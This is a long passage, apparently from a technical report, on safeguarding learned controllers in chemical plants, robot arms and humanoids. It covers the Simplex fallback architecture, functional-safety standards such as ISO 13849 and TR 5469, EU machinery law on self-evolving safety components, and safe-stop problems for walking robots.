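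The protection also depends on how often the plant needs it. Suppose the safety system fails to act one time in 100. If the column reaches the shutdown threshold once in ten years, the control system and the safety system fail together about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller drives the column to the threshold once a year, that rises to once in 100 years with the same safety system. The number of alarms and shutdowns before and after the change would be better evidence of safety than the steam figure, but the companies report neither.

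A fault in a shared sensor can also defeat several layers at once. If the level gauge sticks, the controller acts on a wrong reading, the alarm stays silent and the operator's screen looks normal. Only a safety system with its own gauge would detect the problem.

### The Simplex architecture

Operators at Yokkaichi can stop the AI and return to normal operation. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a stricter version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, and explained it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Because complex software is hard to verify, Sha lets it control the system only while a simple, verified controller could still take over. One of his examples is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller has to keep the aircraft in conditions that a backup based on the 747's older control laws can handle.

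The method has four steps:

1. Engineers list the limits that must hold and design a simple controller that they can analyse completely. It has to keep the machine safe but need not be efficient.
2. They calculate the recovery region, which contains the states from which the simple controller can bring the machine back without breaking a limit.
3. The advanced controller runs. In every cycle, a short piece of decision code predicts where its command would take the machine.
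4. If the predicted state is inside the recovery region, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

For a linear model with state x, measured from the target, engineers can look for a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx always decreases under the simple controller and every state with V ≤ 1 respects all the limits. The decision code then only has to check that V will be at most 1 at the next step. The region where V ≤ 1 is an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and is usually smaller than the true recovery region, so the code sometimes switches to the simple controller unnecessarily.

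The column's liquid level can serve as an example. Suppose the level must not exceed 80%, and the simple controller can reduce the rate of rise by 0.2% per minute in every minute. If the level is rising at r per minute and the fallback needs T minutes to start acting, the level will rise by another

r·T + r²/(2 × 0.2)

This is the braking rule for an axis near the end of its track, with liquid in place of the axis. These are the highest levels at which a switch still works, for an automatic fallback that starts acting after one minute and for an operator who needs ten:

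| Rate of rise per minute | Automatic fallback | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.5% | 67.5% |
| 2% | 68% | 50% |
| 4% | 36% | 0% |

An alarm at 70% would be early enough for the automatic fallback at the slowest fill rate, but too late for an operator at any of the fill rates. At 4% per minute, an operator could prevent the overflow only if the column were empty when they began to respond.

The Yokkaichi plant has an advanced controller and a fallback, but the companies describe neither a recovery region nor an automatic switch. An operator decides whether to switch, and for these two valves "normal DCS operation" means manual adjustment, as before. Heydari Shahna and Mattila's wheeled robot is closer to Simplex because it switches to a simpler controller automatically.

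People can probably take over from the decision code in a process that needed an adjustment only every 15 minutes. A stricter version with Sha's simple controller as the fallback also seems possible. PID and APC failed to hold the level while saving steam, but the simple controller would only have to hold the level, using as much steam as it needed.

### Three ways a fallback can fail

The plant relies on its operators as a fallback for the AI, but they may not be able to take over when needed. They are getting less and less practice, and experienced staff are retiring, which Masutani gave as one reason for adopting the AI. One staff member put the AI's reliability at 100%, which suggests that this person doesn't expect to have to take over.

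If the operators ran the column by hand for one day a month to stay in practice, the average steam saving would fall only from 40% to about 38.7%. They could also practise on the simulator used to train the AI.

A PID controller kept as a software fallback continues to add up past errors while idle. If another controller holds the level slightly off target for a month, the sum can grow so large that the PID controller's first command opens the valve fully. Engineers prevent this by continuously adjusting the idle controller's sum to match the actual valve position.

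Switching away from the AI too late is as bad as not switching at all. Operators take longer to switch than the times in the table if they first have to work out whether an unusual valve movement is clever or a mistake. The phone calls during the 35 days also took time. Letting operators stop the AI without asking anyone would help, as would stating in advance the levels and rates at which they must stop it.

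Switching early also gives up some of the learned controller's benefit. If the fallback ran the column 30% of the time, the steam saving would drop from 40% to 28%, and each handover could disturb the level. Switching back and forth is worse than using either controller alone. The usual remedy is to return control to the learned controller only when the state is well inside the recovery region or, with a latched switch, only after a person has checked what went wrong. A more accurate recovery region reduces unnecessary switches, but it requires a better model and more complicated decision code, and Sha wanted to avoid that complexity.

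### A gas plant and a standard product

In 2025 Yokogawa installed several FKDPP controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They run the unit that removes acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas by washing it with an amine solution, which steam then cleans for reuse. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes a procedure similar to the one at Yokkaichi, in which the controllers were trained on a simulator, evaluated and then connected to CENTUM VP. The controllers took over the unit in three phases. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the plant's interlocks remained intact.

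Yokogawa and Aramco reported initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use, and were still evaluating the results in detail. Control errors are more dangerous here than at Yokkaichi because hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, and washing the gas with less amine may leave less margin before too much hydrogen sulphide remains. Using several controllers also makes a fallback harder to design. If one performs badly, the others will react to the disturbance it causes, and stopping only that one leaves the others running alongside manual control, which they may not have trained with.

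A brewery in Kyoto Prefecture used the same algorithm, FKDPP, to produce a temperature schedule for fermenting beer. This use was much safer because the brewmaster reviewed the whole schedule beforehand and set the temperatures by hand, so nobody had to supervise individual commands. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336.

Yokogawa has also made the technology easier to buy. In February 2023, it launched the technology as a service for a small industrial controller (Yokogawa, 2023), and Tanoguchi says that customers without AI expertise can build a model themselves. In November 2026, the company began selling a version of CENTUM that includes AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Plants in more than 100 countries have installed some 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, according to Yokogawa's *Boosting Industrial Autonomy with AI*.

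In the new version, the learned controller runs as a block in the same station as the PID loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents. This removes the external connection, which could fail and leave a valve at its last setting. But a fault in the station could now disable both the learned controller and the loops that might have to take over from it, which makes the separate safety system more important.

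Each plant also has to evaluate its own model before using it, even though a software update can deliver the controller. At Yokkaichi, the evaluation required a team from both companies, a column that people already knew how to run by hand, and six months of typing in the AI's commands. Gopalakrishnan still expects a typical deployment to take one to two years.

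## Safety functions, standards and law: what may count as protection

An alarm or a shutdown system counts as a layer of protection only if its engineers can show how rarely it fails. Standards set out how to show this for machines, and European law relies on those standards. Few of the supervisors in the research projects described so far would qualify.

Engineers certify safety functions, which are functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping a robot arm when someone opens the gate. This function includes the switch on the gate, the logic that reads the switch and the circuit that stops the motors, because a fault in any of them can leave the arm moving.

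### From a hazard to a required level

The German industry association ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022) describes the procedure. The designer lists the machine's hazards and estimates the risk of each. The designer then changes the machine to remove as many hazards as possible, adds guards and protective devices for the rest, and warns users about any remaining risk. If a protective measure depends on a control system, it is a safety function, and the designer assigns it a required performance level (PL) from a to e.

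Under ISO 13849-1, the main standard for such control systems, this level starts at a. It rises by two steps if the injury could be severe or fatal, by one step if exposure is frequent, and by one step if the person could not avoid the harm. Exposure generally counts as frequent when someone is in the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or for more than a twentieth of the operating time.

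A robot arm that moves at 1.2 m/s beside a worker who loads a part every five minutes could crush the worker's hand. The worker is exposed frequently, and a draft revision that ZVEI describes treats harm as unavoidable whenever the speed exceeds 1 m/s, so the required performance level is e. If the arm moves at no more than 0.25 m/s and the worker can easily see it coming, the required level drops to d. The speed limit must then be a safety function too, because the lower level depends on it.

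### What the levels mean

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the machine without its protection. These are the ranges from guidance by the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2010), with the equivalent time for one machine running day and night:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure | Safety integrity level |
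|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The last column comes from IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for safety systems that use electronics and software. It grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and machinery uses only levels 1 to 3. ISO 13849 also covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts, but refers designers of very complex electronics to IEC 61508.

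Even level d allows failures in a large fleet. If 10,000 arms each run 4,000 hours a year with a function that fails once in a million hours, 40 arms a year lose that function. A failure can injure someone only if they need the protection before the fault is detected.

The failure rates of the parts add up. A scanner with 8 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a controller with 1 × 10⁻⁸ and a drive with 2 × 10⁻⁸ would each reach level e alone, but their combined rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so together they reach only level d.

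Designers usually reach the higher levels by using two channels. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the machine compares them once a day. Independent failures of both channels between two comparisons then occur at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if 2% of failures hit both channels at once, for instance because they share a power supply, this adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 80 times as much, so the shared causes determine which level the design reaches.

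These failure rates cover hardware that breaks at random. A design mistake has no such rate, because it is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Functional safety engineers call such a failure systematic, and the standards address it by requiring a written specification, reviews and tests during development. IEC stresses that these requirements apply in addition to the failure rates and become stricter at higher levels.

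### Why a learned part normally earns no credit

A neural network's mistakes are systematic failures, but the usual process for preventing such failures doesn't suit neural networks. Nobody has written down the correct output for every input, so reviewers have nothing to check the network against. Running the same network on two computers protects against a broken processor, but both copies make the same mistakes. Operating experience accumulates too slowly to make up for this, since even four years without a failure would support only performance level a, the lowest.

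Engineers did write down the rules for research-grade filters, so these filters have more ordinary problems. The filter that Muraccioli and colleagues put on a humanoid, for example, relied on an inaccurate robot model and sometimes found no command that satisfied every limit. A single computer fault could also disable such a filter without anyone noticing. These problems don't rule out certifying a simpler filter. The braking rule for one axis is a short formula, and manufacturers have long sold motor drives with certified limits on speed and position.

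If the learned part does not count as protection, the designer has to assume that it will issue the worst possible command at the worst possible time. Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, and the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that safety calculations normally assume. The stop function takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes the arm at 5 m/s². If the arm holds its speed during the reaction time, it travels 0.2 m before it stops and the person covers 0.48 m, so the function must trigger while they are still 0.68 m apart.

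If the policy instead accelerates at 10 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the arm reaches 2 m/s. It needs 0.55 m to stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time, and the trigger distance doubles to 1.35 m. A certified speed limit would shorten this distance, so such limits are valuable on a machine with a learned controller.

As at the chemical plant, a filter that receives no safety credit can still reduce how often the certified function has to act, but the designer can't use it to justify a lower level for that function.

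### What ISO 10218 requires of robots

ISO 10218 applies these ideas to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as a product, and Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot with its gripper, workpiece and surroundings. For a robot's safety functions, the 2011 edition required level d by default, with a structure in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition is more explicit about which functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be. It divides robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for small, slow and weak ones, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

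The 2025 edition also includes rules for people and robots sharing a space, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. The robot can slow down and stop as a person approaches, or it can limit its force so that contact does not injure the person. The rules treat collaboration as a property of the application, since an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous with a knife.

These requirements concern the safety functions, so they apply whether the robot's motions are programmed or learned. A learned policy can drive an arm that meets ISO 10218 as long as the safety functions work independently of the policy.

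### A certificate for a fast arm without a fence

The Californian company Mantis Robotics announced in *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing laboratory, had certified its arm. The MR-1 carries 5 kg, reaches 0.9 m and moves at up to 10 m/s. Mantis calls it the first high-speed industrial arm certified for use without a fence. Sensors on the arm measure the distance to nearby objects, and the arm adjusts its speed accordingly.

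The certificate covers 47 safety functions at level d, compared with 17 functions on the most common robots, according to the company. The count measures how much the arm can monitor, not how safe it is. Level d means that each function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. It does not guarantee that the sensors detect every hand in every position, which depends on sensing performance.

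The arm also cannot use its top speed near people. Even if it braked at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity, it would need 1 m to stop from 10 m/s, which is more than its reach. Its safety therefore depends on slowing down early enough.

The full text of the announcement names ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard that covers the robot itself. The installer still has to assess the application, including the gripper and the workpiece.

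It is unclear whether any of the 47 functions contains a learned component. Mantis Robotics advertises "Physical AI" but describes the detection as range-based and mentions no training. Comparing a measured distance with a threshold needs no neural network, so the certified part may well be conventional. The announcement is therefore no evidence that a laboratory has accepted a neural network in a safety function, though it is some evidence that certified functions can surround any kind of controller.

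### Standards for AI in safety functions

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published their first general document on AI in functional safety, the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). According to ISO/IEC's final draft (2023), mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid its use. A technical report contains information, not requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

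Its most useful part is a classification of how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples in this table are not from the report:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety system | A network that decides whether a person is near and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no decisions | A network that looks for signs of a failing sensor |
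| B1, B2 | Helps only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions by the resulting function | Training data used to set a threshold (B1) |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The valve controller at Yokkaichi |
| D | Is outside and cannot affect it, because of strict separation | A scheduling program on an isolated computer |

Level C includes AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. Most of the learned controllers described so far belong there, and so do the safety filters, as long as they aren't counted as protection.

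A second scale grades the technology itself. Class I is for AI that developers can build and review with existing safety standards. Class II is for AI that doesn't meet those standards, but developers can identify other suitable methods. Class III is for AI with no known suitable methods. A small, fully checked model could be in Class I even at level A1, while a large neural network that processes camera images is much harder to classify.

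The ISO/IEC draft also warns that if a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour moves away from what the developers tested, which undermines their evidence. Its possible remedies include switching to another controller when a monitor detects a problem, which is close to the Simplex architecture, and using a supervision function to keep the system within safe limits, which is close to a safety filter.

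ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440, a three-part technical specification that can contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for using AI inside a safety function, for guarding an AI system with conventional safety functions, and for using AI to design safety functions. The British standards body BSI, in its own *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 2 as guidance on the same three cases.

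ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so it needs at least one more vote before publication. The draft covers AI inside safety functions, so it at least does not exclude that use in principle.

### When European law requires an outside assessor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gives 14 January, but a July 2023 correction moved the dates by six days, according to IBF Solutions, a compliance firm.

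The regulation applies to robots and factory machines. It excludes cars that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules, rail vehicles, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. A suspension with a learned controller in such a car therefore falls under other rules. A company that builds a robot for use in its own factory counts as the robot's manufacturer.

Manufacturers of most machines assess them themselves and then apply the CE marking. For some products, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised. It can examine the design, audit the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. The regulation treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if the manufacturer sells it separately. Its list of higher-risk products includes safety components and built-in systems "with fully or partially self-evolving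 behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The rules for a robot work out roughly as follows:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Robot with a learned policy and conventional safety functions | The manufacturer |
| Conventional device that detects people | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
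| Self-evolving device that detects people | A notified body |
| Robot with a built-in self-evolving safety function | A notified body, but only for that function |
| Robot that contains a self-evolving safety device a notified body has already assessed | The manufacturer |

Replacing a conventional person detector with a learned one can therefore remove the option of self-assessment, even if both do the same job.

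The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights no longer change after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and this affects how it operates. One recital, which explains the law's purpose, excludes software that is incapable of learning and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but it arguably does not meet the second condition, since nobody programmed its behaviour line by line.

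Another recital justifies outside assessment by citing the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of such systems. Frozen networks are also data-dependent and opaque, so the broad reading seems more plausible, but the wording allows the narrow one. Manufacturers can't rely on either reading until the authorities or the courts decide between them.

Some rules apply to a machine's control system whether or not a notified body is involved. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. Records of safety-related decisions by software must be available for one year, and a log of safety software versions for five years. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times.

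Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. GoOSE, which tunes machine axes, could probably comply because it changes gains but not the limits. Schenke's motor supervisor constantly adjusts its own model of the motor, which would be hard to defend in a certified safety function. The test bench's shutdown avoids this problem because its 16 A threshold is fixed.

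A factory takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations for a robot if it changes the robot's software in a way the manufacturer did not plan for and the change creates a hazard that requires new guards.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act's role

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its requirements for high-risk AI to learned safety components in machines, on top of those in the Machinery Regulation. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so that only a few of the Act's provisions still apply to it directly.

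The requirements for high-risk AI will return through the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add them to that regulation's safety requirements by 2 August 2028. They include rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

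*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, concludes that a manufacturer should no longer need two separate assessments for the same component. It adds that the actual level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

The start date of the Machinery Regulation did not change, although in September 2025 industry groups had requested a delay, partly because authorities might interpret the new requirements differently (*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*, 2025). Manufacturers may therefore have to follow the rules on self-evolving safety components from January 2027 to August 2028 without the detailed AI requirements that will later accompany them.

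The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to its recitals, AI intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. This would exclude a policy that only moves an arm. However, the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that AI still counts if its failure could endanger health and safety. A policy's failure is much less dangerous if an independent safety function stops the arm, so the definition seems to give manufacturers another reason to keep the policy separate from the safety function.

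### Practice in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE marking for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers and has no standard specific to robots. It applies general rules on machine guarding and on cutting power during maintenance, along with employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

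The American version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary, but an inspector can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard, and customers and insurers often ask for compliance. An American factory can therefore install a robot with a learned safety function without the outside assessment that European law would require, but the employer is responsible if the robot injures someone.

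### Should learning stay outside the safety function?

Keeping learned parts outside the safety function has strong practical advantages. The safety function can then be small and conventional, so engineers can analyse it completely. If they assume the worst possible command, developers can retrain the policy as often as they like without repeating the analysis, as long as the new policy does not need more space or speed. In Europe, the manufacturer also avoids assessment by a notified body.

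However, conventional sensors can identify very little. A laser scanner at ankle height measures distances, so it cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, and it cannot detect a hand reaching across a table. A robot that relies on it has to slow down for both people and pallets. In an open warehouse, these limits can make the robot too slow to be useful or leave some hazards uncovered.

The chipmaker NVIDIA concludes that safety systems have to use AI. It sells a computer for this purpose and reports that Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building the computer into its system for detecting people. The computer's chip has a section dedicated to safety, which has its own power and clock, is physically isolated from the main processors and is suitable for SIL 3. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in its conclusion, though conventional sensors do have limits.

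The isolated section addresses hardware faults, but a processor with no faults can still run a network that fails to recognise a kneeling worker in a dark jacket. If a robot meets people 20 times an hour and missing any of them would be dangerous, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows one miss in 20 million encounters. A network that misses one person in 10,000 would fail 2,000 times as often as the limit allows. Several cameras with different networks would help only to the extent that they don't miss the same people.

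If the network can only make the robot slow down or stop in addition to what the certified sensors require, it does not have to count as protection, and its mistakes waste at most some production time. If it can also cancel a slowdown because it has identified an object as a pallet, a mistake can injure someone, so the network is part of the safety function. NVIDIA advertises higher efficiency for robots working alongside people, and a large part of that gain would have to come from cancelling unnecessary slowdowns.

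## Humanoids in factories: the problem of the safe stop

A certified stop function makes a learned policy acceptable on a robot arm because the arm is harmless once it stops moving. But a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If the safety function cuts power to the motors, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop.

### Stop categories

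IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | Robot arm on a fixed base | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Brakes clamp the joints | Falls |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then lose power | Comes to rest, then brakes hold it | Falls after coming to rest, unless it has sat or knelt down |
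| 2 | The machine comes to rest and the power stays on | Holds its position | Stands as long as it can balance |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off. Before the power goes off, a humanoid has to reach a posture that needs no power, so standing still does not complete the stop.

When a humanoid's power is cut, "it can fall over and crush you", according to Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, quoted in a mid-2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The report puts the heaviest humanoids at nearly 200 pounds (91 kg), but Agility Robotics' newest model, the Digit 5, is heavier. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* lists it at 129 kg and 1.81 m tall, with a lifting capacity of 22.7 kg.

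If the Digit 5's centre of mass falls from 1 m above the floor to 0.2 m, it releases 129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m, or about 1,000 joules, about as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 10 m. If brakes locked its joints, the robot would topple like a post, and its head would hit the floor at about √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) = 7.3 m/s. Starting from a lean of 2°, the fall would take roughly 1.5 s, but the last 60° would take only 0.4 s, leaving a bystander little time to react. Without brakes, the knees would fold, and the robot's landing spot would be harder to predict.

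### Why the stop needs the balance controller

A walking robot can't simply halt, because its body keeps moving forward over its feet. To come to rest, it has to put a foot down ahead of its centre of mass, at a distance of about

v × √(z/g)

where v is its speed, z the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 m/s and a height of 1 m, that is 0.16 m. While the robot still stands on its old foot, the distance from that foot to the right spot grows by a factor of e every 0.32 s. If the next foot lands after 0.3 s, it has to land 0.41 m ahead. After 0.5 s it would have to be 0.77 m, which may be further than the leg can reach.

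A humanoid's safe stop takes at least one well-placed step, then a controlled descent to sitting or kneeling. Throughout, the robot needs power, working joints, a motion sensor and a controller that can balance. An arm's brakes work without the policy, but a humanoid's supervisor has to rely on the controller it supervises or on a second one that can also balance.

A robot can rely on its existing balance controller to stay upright when it stops for an unrelated reason, such as a person coming too close or the task software picking the wrong shelf, but not when the controller itself is failing. That controller is increasingly a neural network. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics explains how to train a whole-body control foundation model* (2025) describes Digit's as a network with fewer than a million parameters, trained entirely in simulation over three or four days. Agility calls it an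 "always on" safety layer. The network does prevent falls, but a learned component normally doesn't count as a safety function.

A second balance controller could run on its own computer with its own motion sensor, although it would share the legs and probably the battery with the main controller. It would have to take over while it could still recover the robot's balance, as the simple controller does in the Simplex architecture. A walking robot can pass the point of recovery in a few tenths of a second.

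A backup that only has to sit the robot down seems more realistic than one that can walk. Engineers could test it from every phase of a step, with and without a load. It still wouldn't help if the battery died or a knee seized.

### Digit behind its barrier

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but found that this created a new hazard because the robot would fall when it lost communication with the controller.

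The next version of Digit had an onboard safety PLC, a small industrial computer for safety functions, which can step in if the main control system makes a bad decision. The PLC also gave Digit a category 1 stop. After someone presses the emergency stop, the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d. That rating describes how reliably the PLC performs its own functions, such as ordering the stop, but the balance controller determines whether the robot then stays upright.

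Agility concluded that this was not enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit at a customer's site works behind a physical barrier. Mint mentions Digits in a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, counts nine customer facilities, including ones run by the parts maker Schaeffler and by Toyota's Canadian subsidiary.

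Barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 m².

### Digit 5 and Halos

Agility wants to remove the barrier with the Digit 5, which it unveiled on 15 September 2026. It aims for "cooperative safety", in which people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, distinguished this from collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at once. She told Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that "there are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots."

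The Digit 5 uses AI and several kinds of sensor to detect people. An independent safety controller then makes the robot move away, stop or sit down. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the robot moves aside or waits if the person is some distance away, and may fold its legs and sit if the person comes very close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a case in which it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

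Sitting is a sensible safe state, because a seated robot has much less height to fall from and can probably lose power without toppling, but sitting down takes time. If the robot needs 2 s to detect a person and sit, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. To keep them beyond the 1.81 m that it could reach by falling, the robot has to detect them 5 m away. Someone coming round a corner 3 m away would reach the robot just before it finished sitting. Agility's announcement gives neither the detection range nor the time.

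The detection system runs on hardware and software from Halos for Robotics, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 22 June. Halos combines NVIDIA's safety computer (IGX Thor) with sensor connections, an operating system for safety software, and a laboratory that helps manufacturers prepare for certification. In June the operating system was available only in early access, and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting whether the main parts were ready for certification. TÜV SÜD had inspected the chip and the core software, but against a standard for cars.

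NVIDIA says that its laboratory will check Digit's safety software against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and the report TR 5469 before an outside body certifies it. The American accreditation body ANAB has approved the laboratory, which is some assurance of competence. But NVIDIA sells the computer and, according to Agility Robotics (2026), has invested in Agility, so the outside certificate will be much stronger evidence than the laboratory's findings.

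Agility's public statements differ on how much progress it has made on cooperative safety. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company says "we have solved it". In September 2026, its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, described a safety case that the company was still building. In an October 2026 release, Agility called work close to people a "goal". The later statements are more credible because early access starts only in the first half of 2027, and general sales start by the end of that year.

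Agility reports one independent evaluation of Digit, conducted on a customer's production line against workplace safety standards that OSHA administers. It covered mechanical, shock and interaction hazards, according to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*. Since every Digit in the field works behind a barrier, the evaluation is evidence that the robot and its barrier are safe together, but it can't show that the robot is safe without one.

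### Controlled collapse, outside cameras and wheels

The German company Neura Robotics takes a different approach with its 80 kg humanoid, the 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a joint such as the knee stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

Steering the collapse deals with faults that make sitting down impossible, and it keeps the robot from landing on someone two metres away, but it requires power in the remaining joints. The fall still releases about 630 joules if the centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, which could hurt a person leaning over the robot. Reger's description is a manufacturer's claim, and the article mentions no test of it.

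Other companies use sensors outside the robot. Fort Robotics, in Philadelphia, combines data from several sources on people's positions and postures so that the robot can respond to them. NVIDIA offers open-source software that uses cameras around the site to change the robot's behaviour. A ceiling camera could see the person behind the corner and give the robot the seconds it needs to stop safely.

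But outside sensors bring back the communication problem that made earlier Digits fall. If the connection fails, the robot has to slow down or sit down on its own, using only its onboard equipment. That way, the cameras can extend the robot's view, but it doesn't need them to stay upright.

The simplest solution is to use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robots' batteries and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robots will not fall. Such a machine can use an ordinary category 0 or 1 stop. Factories with flat floors would need a good reason to choose legs, such as stairs or aisles too narrow for a stable base.

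### Incidents and the Figure AI lawsuit

The Wall Street Journal's report mentions two mishaps that spread online. A humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Tech Briefs mentions an earlier video of a humanoid's "meltdown", which Wise cited as an example of uncontrolled movement. None of these accounts gives an engineering explanation, so it is unclear whether the robots had a stop function that anyone could reach in time, or whether one failed.

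Humanoid makers say they know of no one their robots have seriously hurt or killed. That is only partly reassuring, because few humanoids work near people, and barriers have kept workers away from the Digit robots.

The most specific public allegations come from a lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure AI. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

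In the complaint, as reported in Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*, Gruendel says he warned that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also alleges that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to two prospective investors. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports that, according to the filing, the dangerous forces occurred in tests of the Figure 02 model.

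Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, that his allegations are false, and that it will discredit them in court. Gruendel has asked for damages and a jury trial. As of early December 2026, no judgment or settlement appears to be public, so his claims about the forces remain allegations.

A fast arm could plausibly produce forces of that size. If a forearm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits something rigid at 5 m/s and stops within 5 mm, the average force is 7,500 N. A few thousand newtons can fracture a skull. A stop function would barely help, because with a reaction time of 0.1 s the arm travels half a metre before it starts to brake. Protecting people from blows therefore requires limiting the arm's speed whenever someone is within reach.

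### A standard for robots that must balance

The safety functions in ISO 10218 assume that a stopped robot stays where it is. ISO is therefore writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, and publication is expected by mid-2028.

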